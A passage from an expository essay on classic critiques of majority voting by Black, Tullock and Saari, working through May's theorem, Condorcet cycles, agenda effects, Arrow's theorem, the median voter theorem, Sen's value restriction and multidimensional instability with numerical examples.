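# Classic critiques of majority voting: Black, Tullock and Saari

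## Majority voting, preference orders and majority cycles

Under majority voting, a group chooses the option that more voters support. Parliaments, committees and electorates use it, and most people consider it the obvious way to choose between two options. Problems arise when there are three or more options, or when some voters have far more at stake than others. The best-known analyses of these problems come from Duncan Black, who studied when majority votes fail to produce a stable winner; Gordon Tullock, who argued that majorities approve measures that cost more than they are worth; and Donald Saari, who studied what information in the ballots is lost when votes are counted. Their work belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and to the related field of public choice, which Mueller defines in *Public Choice III* as the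 application of economics to political science.

### Two alternatives: May's theorem

Suppose a group must choose between x and y. Each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. Under simple majority rule x wins if more voters prefer x than prefer y, y wins in the opposite case, and equal numbers produce a tie. The mathematician Kenneth May gave the standard argument for this rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule meeting four conditions:

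1. Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result (x, y or a tie) for every possible combination of votes.
2. Anonymity, which May called being "egalitarian": if two voters exchange votes, the result stays the same.
3. Neutrality: if every voter reverses his or her vote, the result reverses too.
4. Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, x wins outright.

Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out the proof by coding a vote for x as 1, indifference as 0 and a vote for y as −1. If the rule chose x when there were as many 1s as −1s, neutrality would require it to choose y when every vote was reversed. But the reversed list has the same number of 1s, 0s and −1s, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. If one voter then moves towards x, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for x, and every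 further vote for x keeps it a win. By neutrality the same holds for y, so the rule is simple majority rule.

Dropping any one condition allows other rules. Requiring two-thirds support for x violates neutrality because it favours y. Counting one member's vote twice violates anonymity. A rule that declares a tie unless the vote is unanimous violates positive responsiveness, since one voter switching sides usually doesn't change the result. Ties also force real assemblies to give up one of the conditions. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that giving the chair a casting vote violates anonymity, and that letting the status quo survive a tie violates neutrality.

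One limit of May's result is that votes take only the values 1, 0 and −1, so they don't record intensity, meaning how much a voter gains or loses from the outcome. If a proposal brings two voters 10 dollars each and costs a third voter 100 dollars, it passes by two to one, and simple majority rule still meets all four of May's conditions.

May's theorem is also limited to two alternatives. May thought this was enough, because one could build a group's choice from a larger set out of its choices between pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise choices form an order. If the group picks x over y, y over z and z over x, those results don't determine what it should pick from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, many methods satisfy May's conditions, so the theorem no longer singles out one of them.

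### Rankings, profiles and rival winners

For three or more alternatives, voting theorists start from rankings. A voter's ranking, or preference order, lists the alternatives from best to worst. It must cover every pair and be transitive, meaning that a voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A profile lists how many voters hold each ranking. Theorists usually assume that voters vote sincerely, so that their ballots match their rankings.

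There are several ways to choose a winner from a profile. Under plurality, the alternative with the most first places wins. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place among three alternatives (3, 2, 1 and 0 among four), and the alternative with the highest total wins. Both are positional methods, which give points according to an alternative's place on each ballot. In a pairwise majority vote between two alternatives, the one that more voters prefer wins. An alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent in the debate over voting rules.

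These rules can disagree about one and the same profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

The results are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Borda points | 24 | 44 | 38 | 20 |
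| Pairwise votes won | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A wins under plurality, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last and A loses to each of the others head-to-head. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. B wins the Borda count. The argument for C is stability, since no majority would vote to replace C with anyone else. The argument for B is based on margins, since B loses to C by only one vote and beats D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by only 14 to 7. An alternative's Borda total equals the number of votes it receives across all its pairwise contests (for B, 13 + 10 + 21 = 44), so the Borda count takes into account the size of each victory, while Condorcet's criterion considers only who wins.

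C's wins also show why it can be misleading to speak of "the majority" as one group of people. The eleven voters who prefer C to B are not the same people as the thirteen who prefer C to A. Miller makes the general point that an alternative ranked first by more than half of the voters beats every rival with the support of that same majority, whereas any other Condorcet winner may need a different majority to beat each rival.

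### The three-voter cycle

A Condorcet winner need not exist at all. Condorcet discovered this in 1785, and the smallest example has three voters and three alternatives:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In a vote between A and B, voters 1 and 3 prefer A, so A wins by two to one. In a vote between B and C, voters 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins by two to one. If the group's preferences were transitive, as each voter's are, A would also beat C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C wins by two to one. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a majority cycle, and whichever alternative is chosen, a majority prefers another.

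Each voter in the example has a transitive ranking. The inconsistency appears only when one combines the choices of three different majorities (voters 1 and 3, voters 1 and 2, and voters 2 and 3), and no voter belongs to all three.

Changing the counting rule does not produce a winner here. Each alternative is ranked first once, second once and third once, so plurality gives each one vote and the Borda count gives each three points. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on voting methods shows that no rule can pick a single winner from this profile while treating all voters alike (anonymity) and all alternatives alike (neutrality). If such a rule picked A, and the alternatives were then renamed so that A became B, B became C and C became A, neutrality would require the rule to pick B. But the renamed profile contains the same three rankings, held by different voters, so anonymity would require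 the rule to pick A again. Any rule that meets both conditions must therefore produce a tie, and the assembly needs some other way to break it.

### Agendas

In many assemblies that device is the agenda, the order in which the alternatives come to a vote. Two alternatives meet first, the loser drops out, and the winner meets the next one. With the three voters above, the possible orders give these results:

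| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The last alternative on the agenda wins each time, because in a three-way cycle every alternative beats exactly one other and loses to exactly one other. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only alternative it can beat, so it loses to the remaining one. A chair who sets the order and knows the members' rankings can therefore get any of the three alternatives chosen by putting it last.

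This assumes that members vote sincerely. In the first order, voter 1 ends up with C, their last choice. By voting for B over A in the first round, voter 1 could send B to the final round, where it beats C. If all three voters reason ahead like this, the alternative introduced last no longer wins, but the order still determines the result. The first order now leads to B, and the other two lead to C and A.

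With more alternatives, a chair can do worse damage. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, three voters rank four candidates B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. The chair first puts A against B, and A wins by two to one. C then beats A, and D beats C, each by two to one. The group elects D even though all three voters prefer B, which was eliminated in the first vote.

Miller illustrates a majority cycle with the Powell Amendment of the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem in the US Congress, regularly proposed adding a ban on racial discrimination to bills giving federal money to the states, including one for aid to education. Northern Democrats preferred the bill with the ban, then the bill without it, then no aid. Southern Democrats preferred the bill without the ban, then no aid, then the bill with the ban. Republicans, who mostly opposed federal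 aid but supported the ban, preferred no aid, then the bill with the ban, then the bill without it. No bloc had a majority. If A is the amended bill, B the plain bill and C no aid, the three blocs have the same rankings as voters 1, 2 and 3. Legislatures in the Anglo-American tradition generally vote on amendments first, then choose between the resulting bill and the status quo. With these preferences, the amendment passes and the amended bill then fails, although a majority preferred the plain bill to no bill. The political scientist William Riker presented the episode as a real majority cycle. Gerry Mackie, a critic of Riker, disputes many of his examples, so it is safer to use the case to illustrate how a cycle works than to prove that one occurred.

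Choosing the order of the votes gives no power over the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner and members vote sincerely. The Condorcet winner wins every vote it enters, wherever it is placed on the agenda.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two alternatives, no voting procedure can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form, which has five conditions. The procedure must accept every possible profile of individual rankings (unrestricted domain). It must always return a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering). If every voter prefers one alternative to another, the group ranking must agree (weak Pareto). There must be no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want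 (non-dictatorship). The group's ranking of any two alternatives must depend only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Pairwise majority voting meets all of these except social ordering, as the three-voter cycle shows. The Borda count always yields a ranking but violates independence, because moving a third alternative up or down on some ballots can reverse the order of the other two.

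The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 to the demand for a group ranking, complaining that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow answered in the second edition of his book that transitivity matters because it makes the final choice independent of the path the group takes to reach it. The agendas above give that answer some support, because a decision that depends on the order of business can be troubling even if one does not think of the committee as a person.

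### Black, Tullock and Saari

Duncan Black (1908–1991) studied mathematics and physics at the University of Glasgow before switching to economics. His friend, the economist Ronald Coase, recalls in Black and Newing (1998), *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, that Black found his subject in a lecture on politics. Black's 1948 papers treated a committee much as an economist treats a market. Members have preferences, and the theorist looks for an equilibrium, which in a committee is a motion that no other motion can defeat. The failure he studied is therefore the absence of such a motion. His best-known result is that one exists when preferences are single-peaked, meaning roughly that the alternatives lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, quotes a tribute in which Tullock credits Black with the first six articles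 in public choice and calls him the field's founder.

Tullock had trained as a lawyer and served as an American diplomat before he took up a fellowship at the University of Virginia in 1958, at the age of 36. There, as Rowley recounts, he formed a lasting partnership with Buchanan and wrote the paper that made his name, Tullock (1959), *Problems of Majority Voting*. In it he argued that when voters who care strongly about one measure trade their votes on others, the resulting majorities spend too much. *The Calculus of Consent*, which he and Buchanan published in 1962, praises Black but finds his approach too narrow. In the chapter available online as Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*, they object that Black took issues one at a time, when a voting rule shows its effects only over a series of issues.

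Readers of Tullock also have to distinguish three quantities that are all called voting costs. External cost is the loss a person expects from collective decisions that go against his or her interest. Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of the 1962 book, compares it to smoke from a neighbour's chimney, because a tax that someone pays unwillingly for services to other people is imposed from outside, just as soot on the laundry is. Decision cost is the time and effort a group spends reaching the agreement its rule requires. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock relate this cost to the share of the group that must agree, and they regard it as the only rational economic ground for accepting less than unanimity. The cost of casting a vote falls on the individual, who has to go to the polls and learn enough to choose well. It raises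 the puzzle of why self-interested people vote at all, which Mueller traces to the economist Anthony Downs, who posed it in 1957.

Saari, an American mathematician, turned to voting after working on the motion of celestial bodies, and published his main books on the subject in 1995 and 2001. He studied how voting methods lose information. A plurality count ignores everything below first place. Pairwise votes drop the connection between one voter's choices in different pairs, so the totals don't show that every voter had a transitive ranking. He argues that the three rankings in the cycle cancel out, and he prefers the Borda count because it treats them as a tie. Those who favor electing the Condorcet winner do not accept that conclusion.

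## Black's theorem: one dimension, single peaks and the median voter

Some combinations of rankings produce majority cycles, which can leave pairwise majority voting without a winner. Black showed that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along one line, the median voter's favourite alternative beats every other.

### The committee and its motions

Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-Making*, described a committee that votes on motions about a single topic. The committee could be a few people or a whole constituency, and the motions could be candidates for a post. Black took the motions as given. Each member ranks them all and votes according to that ranking. The committee puts each motion against every other, which takes ten votes for five motions, and adopts the Condorcet winner, the motion, if any, that wins a simple majority every time.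 There can be at most one, because two such motions would each have to beat the other.

Black drew each member's ranking as a curve, with the motions along the horizontal axis and the more preferred motions higher up. Only the order of the heights matters. A member who finds the second choice almost as good as the first has the same ranking as one who can barely tolerate the second choice, so this model leaves out intensity of preference, as May's does.

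### Single-peaked preferences

A member's preferences are single-peaked on a given line if the member has one favourite point, the peak, and prefers the nearer to it of any two motions on the same side. The definition does not restrict how the member ranks motions on opposite sides of the peak. A member whose favourite budget is 40 must prefer 50 to 60 and 30 to 20, but may rank 60 above or below 30. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, distinguishes this from the stronger assumption of Euclidean preferences, under which a member always prefers the motion closer to the peak, even when the two motions are on opposite sides.

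A profile is single-peaked if the motions can be arranged along one line so that every member ranks them lower the farther they lie from his or her peak in either direction. Members can have different peaks, but the order of the motions must be the same for everyone.

With three alternatives, a simpler test is whether there is at least one that no voter ranks last. If the line runs A, B, C, then B is the compromise, and voters may hold the rankings ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, but not ACB or CAB, which put B last. The three-voter cycle fails this test because each alternative is some voter's last choice.

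Puppe (2016) points out in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* that, with four or more alternatives, passing the test on every set of three is not quite enough to guarantee a single line that fits every voter. Suppose one voter ranks D, A, B, C and another ranks D, C, B, A. Two voters can put at most two alternatives last in any set of three, so every set passes. But the opposed rankings of A, B and C force B to lie between A and C. If D is on A's side of B, the second voter prefers both C and D to B, which lies between them. If D is on C's side, the first voter prefers both A and D to B, which again lies between them. No single line fits both voters, even though both rank D first.

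Black expected single peaks in a number of practical problems, especially when the motions are quantities. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black – On the rationale of group decision-making*, mentions the legal school-leaving age. The condition can also be plausible for parties. Robin Farquharson (1966), in a letter to the *Spectator*, applied it to British politics, reasoning that Conservatives would generally prefer the Liberals to Labour. If 42 per cent of voters are Conservative, 14 per cent Liberal and 44 per cent Labour, and both large groups rank the Liberals second, the Liberals beat the Conservatives by 58 to 42 and Labour by 56 to 44 head to head. A plurality election would give Labour the seat.

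However, a numerical scale does not guarantee single peaks. For example, a parent might use the local state school only if it is very well funded, and otherwise pay for a private one. This parent likes high school spending best, low spending with low taxes second, and medium spending least. If a second voter ranks low, medium, high and a third ranks medium, high, low, majority voting produces the three-voter cycle again.

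### The median motion

A committee of five must set a library's budget. The members have single-peaked preferences, and their favourite amounts, in thousands of pounds, are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, so the median is 40.

Suppose someone proposes less than 40, say 30. The members whose peaks are 40, 70 and 90 vote for 40, because neither amount exceeds their peaks and 40 is closer to them. They are a majority however the other two vote. If someone proposes more than 40, say 60, the members with peaks at 10, 20 and 40 prefer 40 by the same reasoning. So 40 beats any other amount.

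The general proof has the same two steps. Suppose there are *n* members, with *n* odd, and their peaks are numbered from left to right, so the median peak is number (*n* + 1)/2. The median member and the (*n* − 1)/2 members further right vote for the motion at the median peak over any motion to its left. That gives it (*n* + 1)/2 votes, one more than the number of remaining members. Similarly, the median member and everyone further left vote for it over any motion to its right.

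The size of the majority can vary, because single-peakedness leaves some votes open:

| Motion against 40 | Sure to vote for 40 | Sure to vote against 40 | Could vote either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40, 70, 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 40, 70, 90 | 10, 20 | none |
| 70 | 10, 20, 40 | 70, 90 | none |
| 90 | 10, 20, 40 | 90 | 70 |

The winner is the median peak, not the average. The average of the five peaks is 46, which loses to 40 by three votes to two. If the member at 90 wanted 900 instead, the average would rise to 208, but the committee would still choose 40.

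Black's theorem still holds if nobody has proposed exactly 40, because a member's peak in his model is the member's favourite among the motions put forward. If these are 10, 30, 60 and 90, the member who would ideally spend 40 likes either 30 or 60 best, and that motion will win.

### Even-numbered committees

If the member at 90 leaves, the remaining peaks are 10, 20, 40 and 70, and there is no single median. A vote between any two of 20, 30 and 40 ends two to two. Miller shows that every point from the lower middle peak to the upper one is unbeaten, and that there is no Condorcet winner unless these two peaks coincide. The core, the set of alternatives that no other can defeat, contained only 40 in the five-member committee but is now the whole interval from 20 to 40.

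Black let the chair settle ties. If the chair is one of the four members, a casting vote has the same effect as adding a fifth member with the chair's preferences. A chair whose peak is 10 or 20 makes the median 20, and one whose peak is 40 or 70 makes it 40. The chair can therefore choose only between the two middle peaks.

Stricter voting rules also widen the core. If the original five members needed four votes to change the budget, no motion could defeat a budget from 20 to 70. Under unanimity, the range would be 10 to 90.

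### Why the whole majority ranking is consistent

A Condorcet winner can exist even when the motions below it form a cycle. Black showed that single-peaked preferences also rule out these cycles. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, the majority's preferences over all the motions are transitive.

To see why, take any three motions, and let *y* be the one in the middle of the line. If the three formed a cycle, a majority would prefer one of the others, *u*, to *y*, and a majority would prefer the third, *v*, to *u*. Any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member, and that member would rank *v* first, *u* second and *y* last. But no member with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle motion last, so the three motions cannot form a cycle.

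A Condorcet winner wins under any agenda if everyone votes sincerely, so a knockout of four votes can replace Black's ten pairwise votes. Because the majority preference is also transitive, the remaining motions still have a clear order if 40 is then withdrawn.

Miller shows that the committee shares the median voter's whole ranking when preferences are Euclidean, but single-peakedness alone guarantees only that they share the same top choice. Suppose the member at 40, the median voter, prefers 10 to 70, while the member at 20, who especially dislikes cuts, prefers 70 to 10. Both rankings are single-peaked. In a vote between 10 and 70, the members at 20, 70 and 90 choose 70, so the median voter loses.

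### Committees and competing parties

Textbooks often present the median voter theorem as a claim that political parties move to the centre. That claim comes from Anthony Downs, who in 1957 developed remarks the economist Harold Hotelling had made in 1929. Downs's candidates choose their positions to win, whereas Black's motions are fixed before anyone votes.

Both arguments use the fact that the median position beats any other. If the five library voters were an electorate and one candidate promised any budget other than 40, a rival who promised 40 would win, so each candidate has a reason to move to 40. But to predict that both will move there, we must assume that there are only two candidates, that they care more about winning than about policy, that they can adopt any position and be believed, and that all voters turn out and judge them on this one issue. In Black's committee, somebody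 only has to propose the median motion, and Miller notes that whatever the status quo, a majority of the members would gain by proposing it.

A third candidate can upset the prediction. Suppose there are 100 voters at each of the five peaks and two candidates at 40. A newcomer at 50 gets the 200 voters at 70 and 90 and wins under plurality, because the other two split the remaining 300 and get about 150 each. In a pairwise vote, a candidate at 40 would still beat the newcomer by 300 to 200. This result doesn't contradict Black's theorem, which concerns pairwise votes, not plurality elections.

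Black applied his theory to elections in which the candidates are given in advance. Black (1949), in *The Theory of Elections in Single-Member Constituencies*, asked which candidate ought to win, given every elector's full ranking, and acknowledged that this meant jumping from "is" to "ought". He assumed sincere voting. In a note he added that tactics would make no difference if all electors were equally skilled at them, since the majority candidate has more supporters than any rival.

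### Can voters gain by lying?

Suppose that instead of holding pairwise votes, the library committee asks each member to write down a favourite budget and adopts the median of the five. The member at 20 would like less than 40, but reporting 0 leaves the median at 40, and reporting 60 raises it to 60, which is worse. The members at 70 and 90 would like more than 40, but reporting higher numbers leaves the median unchanged, and reporting less than 40 can only lower it. The member at 40 already has the best possible result. Nobody can gain by misreporting, so the rule is strategy-proof.

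Averaging the numbers would be far easier to exploit. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 46, but the member who prefers 90 could raise it to 90 by reporting 310.

Lying as a group does not help either. To raise the median above 40, at least one member whose peak is 40 or lower must report a number above 40, and that member ends up worse off. The same holds in reverse for lowering it. This property is called group strategy-proofness, and it also holds for a wider family of median rules. Kivinen and Tumennasan (2025) start from it in *Robust Median Voter Rules*.

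Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified that family. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that when voters may hold any ranking and three or more outcomes are possible, every non-dictatorial rule for picking one winner sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. Moulin restricted voters to single-peaked preferences and had them report only their peaks. He then looked for strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike and never choose an outcome when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. These rules all take the median of the reported peaks and a smaller number of fixed ballots. With two fixed ballots at 0, for example, the library committee would take the median of 0, 0, 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, which is 20. Fixed ballots let a group build in a bias towards low spending without giving anyone a reason to lie. Weymark (2011), in *A unified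 approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of the result for cases where only some points on the line are available.

This protection does not extend to every procedure that would elect the median under sincere voting. Suppose the library committee holds a knockout, first 20 against 40 and then the winner against 55, and that preferences are Euclidean. If everyone votes sincerely, 40 wins. But the members at 70 and 90 can vote for 20 in the first round, so that it beats 40 by four votes to one. In the second round, 55 beats 20 with the votes of the members at 40, 70 and 90. The two high spenders have moved the budget from 40 to 55. The members at 10 and 20 could have stopped them by voting for 40 in the first round, even though they prefer 20. Black's own procedure requires the winning motion to beat every other. The manoeuvre cannot get 55 adopted there,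 because 55 would still have to beat 40, but it could leave the committee with no winner.

### Sen's value restriction

The proof that single-peakedness prevents cycles used only the fact that no voter ranks the middle alternative last. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen published a more general condition that also prevents cycles, called value restriction. Every set of three alternatives must include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

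The overlapping majorities show why this is enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The majorities for A over B and for B over C share a voter, who ranks A, B, C. Similarly, some voter must rank B, C, A, and another must rank C, A, B. Each alternative appears in first, second and third place, so the profile violates value restriction. Mintz-Woo (2009), in *“A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions” by Amartya K. Sen*, states the version that allows for indifference. For every set of three alternatives, it requires an odd number of "concerned" voters, those who are not indifferent among all three.

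For a case that value restriction covers and single-peakedness does not, let a council choose between no stadium (A), a stadium by the river (B) and a stadium by the station (C). Some councillors oppose any stadium, and the others prefer either site to nothing:

| Councillors | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Each alternative is last for somebody, so no arrangement of the alternatives along a line makes these preferences single-peaked. But nobody ranks A second. B beats C by three to two, and both beat A by three to two, so the council has a consistent ranking with B, the river site, on top.

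Value restriction, Sen's condition, is sufficient to exclude cycles but not necessary, because it depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold them. If three voters rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B, the profile violates the condition, but A still beats both B and C because three of the five voters rank it first. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, suggest that the gap between Sen's condition and a necessary and sufficient one may be too narrow for an appealing generalisation.

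For three alternatives, Haddad (2021), in *Comments on Sen's Restricted Preferences and Rational Choice*, arranges the six possible rankings in a circle so that each differs from the next by one swap of neighbours: ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC. With an odd number of voters, there is no cycle exactly when the circle contains four consecutive rankings such that a majority of voters hold one of the first three and a majority hold one of the last three. In the three-voter cycle, the voters occupy every other place on the circle. If three consecutive places contain two voters, the three starting one place later contain only one, so the condition fails.

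### Ordering the voters instead of the alternatives

Single-crossing is another condition that excludes cycles. It requires that voters can be placed on a line so that, for every pair of alternatives, all those who prefer one stand on one side of all those who prefer the other. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, argue that ordering people by income, productivity or ideology can be more natural than ordering policies. In their example, an income tax pays for equal transfers to everyone. People's preferences over tax rates may have more than one peak, but ordering the voters by productivity still satisfies single-crossing.

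Their smallest example has three voters, standing in this order:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | X | Z | Y |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |

Only voter 3 prefers Y to X or Z to X, and only voter 1 prefers Y to Z, so in each pair the voter who disagrees with the other two is at one end of the line. The profile is not single-peaked, because each alternative is ranked last once. The majority ranking is X, Z, Y, the same as voter 2's. When voters can be lined up this way, everyone on at least one side of the middle voter shares that voter's preference between any given two alternatives, and together they make a majority. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's entire ranking therefore becomes the group's ranking, which is more than Black's condition guarantees.

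Preferences can be single-peaked without being single-crossing. Suppose three voters rank A, B, D, C; D, B, A, C; and B, A, C, D. These preferences are single-peaked on the line C, A, B, D. But voter 1 is alone in preferring A to B, voter 2 is alone in preferring D to A, and voter 3 is alone in preferring C to D. In a single-crossing order, a voter who is alone on some pair cannot stand between the other two, so none of the three can go in the middle and no such order exists.

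### How much agreement majority voting needs

Black proved that majority voting can work, but his theorem is also a critique because it applies only under a restrictive condition. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result by giving up unrestricted domain, so a group must already have a lot in common before the theorem guarantees a majority winner.

The members don't have to agree on what is best. One can want the lowest budget and another the highest, and their rankings can be exact opposites. They have to agree on what the choice is about. With *m* alternatives there are *m*! possible rankings, and only 2^(*m*−1) of them are single-peaked on any given line. Puppe also reports the size of the largest sets of rankings that rule out cycles, however many voters hold each one, provided the total is odd:

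| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on one line | Largest set that rules out cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |

Even the least restrictive condition that guarantees no cycles excludes almost 94 per cent of the possible rankings of six alternatives. These figures measure the share of rankings that must be excluded to rule out cycles with certainty, not how often cycles happen. A group can hold many of the excluded rankings and still have a clear winner.

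Puppe proved a result that limits how far single-peakedness can be replaced by a less demanding restriction. Suppose a set of rankings always gives transitive majorities for odd numbers of voters, ranks every alternative first at least once, and contains two exactly opposite rankings. Suppose also that any ranking in the set can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time, without leaving the set. Then all its rankings are single-peaked on a common line. Puppe calls this a conditional defence of single-peakedness, and observes that it also gives us reason to doubt that majorities will be consistent where single-peakedness is doubtful.

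The evidence on whether real voters meet the condition is mixed. Puppe cites work suggesting that deliberation and repeated contact can bring preferences closer to being single-peaked, and other work that doubts the condition holds on issues where compromise is hard and seeking it risks deadlock. The Powell Amendment shows how the condition can fail. If the only issue had been how much federal aid schools should receive, the blocs might have lined up from those wanting the most to those wanting the least. But the amendment added racial segregation to the decision, and with the preferences described earlier, each of the three outcomes was some bloc's last choice. Black knew that there is often no winning motion when preferences are not single-peaked. With two or more independent issues, there is usually no winner even when preferences are well-behaved.

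In his 1958 book, Black proposed combining pairwise voting with the Borda count. His rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise (Barberà and Bossert, 2025, *A characterization of black's voting rule*). Suppose three voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two and C beats A by four to three, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda totals are 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so Black's rule elects A, although four of the seven voters prefer C to A.

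## Why the median winner disappears when votes concern several dimensions

Black's theorem requires all the alternatives to lie along one line. Many decisions have at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend and what to spend it on. Majority voting then usually has no winner, even if every voter's preferences have a single peak.

### Dividing a fixed sum

Suppose three people divide £90 by majority vote, and each cares only about his or her own share. They begin with an equal split:

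| Proposal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 0 | 55 | 35 | 2 and 3 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 70 | 1 and 3 |
| Fourth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 and 2 |

Four majority votes bring them back to the equal split. In any division, at least one person receives something, and the other two can vote to take that share and split it between themselves. Every division therefore loses to another, so the core is empty.

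The problem has two dimensions because any two shares determine the third. It is also a case of pure conflict, since one person's gain is always somebody else's loss. But majority voting can fail in the same way when the members' aims are much closer together.

### Three members and two issues

Suppose a three-member library committee must decide how much to spend on books and how much on staff. In thousands of pounds, member 1 wants 40 for books and 40 for staff, written (40, 40). Member 2 wants (60, 40) and member 3 wants (50, 60). These points form a triangle on a graph with books on one axis and staff on the other. The members have Euclidean preferences, meaning that each prefers whichever of any two policies is closer to their own point.

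The median is 50 for books and 40 for staff, but (50, 40) is not a Condorcet winner, because members 1 and 3 prefer (45, 45). Member 1's favourite is 7.1 away from (45, 45) and 10 away from (50, 40), and member 3's is 15.8 and 20 away. Members 2 and 3 prefer (55, 50) to (45, 45), and members 1 and 2 prefer (50, 40) to (55, 50). The members' rankings of these three policies match those in the three-voter cycle.

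Every other policy loses too. If a policy is off the straight line between two members' favourites, both members would gain by moving to the nearest point on that line. A policy can therefore be unbeaten only if it lies on all three sides of the triangle at once, and no point does. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, gives the general version for Euclidean preferences. Each coalition large enough to win has a smallest region without dents that contains its members' favourites, and the core consists of the points that all these regions share.

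### Black and Newing, and Plott's condition

Black and the mathematician R. A. Newing studied two-issue decisions in *Committee Decisions with Complementary Valuation* (1951). Valuations are complementary when a member's view on one issue depends on the decision about another. For example, a member might want a library to open longer only if it can pay enough staff. Black and Newing drew each member's preferences as contour lines around a favourite point, and found that a three-member committee has a majority winner only in special cases. One member's favourite must lie on the contract curve of the other two, which is the set of policies from which no move benefits them both. With Euclidean preferences, where the contours are circles, this curve is the straight line between their favourites, so all three favourites must lie on one line.

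The economist Charles Plott extended the analysis to any number of voters in 1967. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) state his condition in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. It applies when there are finitely many voters, their utility functions are differentiable, and at most one voter has the policy being considered as their favourite. No nearby policy can then defeat that policy if and only if all the other voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions.

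Suppose five members have favourites at (50, 50), (20, 50), (90, 50), (50, 10) and (50, 70). Two members want to move from (50, 50) in opposite directions along the books axis, and two along the staff axis. Any new proposal can attract at most one member of each pair, because a move towards one is a move away from the other. The member at (50, 50) opposes every change, so no proposal gets more than two votes. The members of each pair must lie in opposite directions from the centre, but they don't need to be equally far from it.

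A small change can upset this balance. If the last member's favourite shifts from (50, 70) to (60, 70), the policy (53, 49) beats (50, 50) by three votes to two. No other policy becomes the winner, because with an odd number of members the pairing works only around somebody's favourite, and the other four favourites are all on the outer edge of the group. In one dimension, by contrast, a small change in the members' favourites might move the median, but there is always a winner.

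There are exceptions. McKelvey and colleagues show that if two of five voters share a favourite, it can win even though the other three don't balance. Four voters with Euclidean preferences on two issues always have an unbeaten policy. If their favourites form a four-sided figure, that policy is where the diagonals cross. The guarantee does not extend to larger even-numbered groups. In *The Instability of Instability*, Tovey (1991) proved that if voters' favourites are drawn at random in two dimensions, the probability of an unbeaten policy approaches zero as the number of voters grows. With 22 voters, it is below 1 per cent.

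McKelvey and colleagues extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters and concluded that an exact equilibrium would be rare even in a very large electorate. The condition is still demanding because, with Euclidean preferences, any wedge drawn outwards from the winning policy must contain the same share of voters' favourites as the opposite wedge.

### McKelvey's theorem

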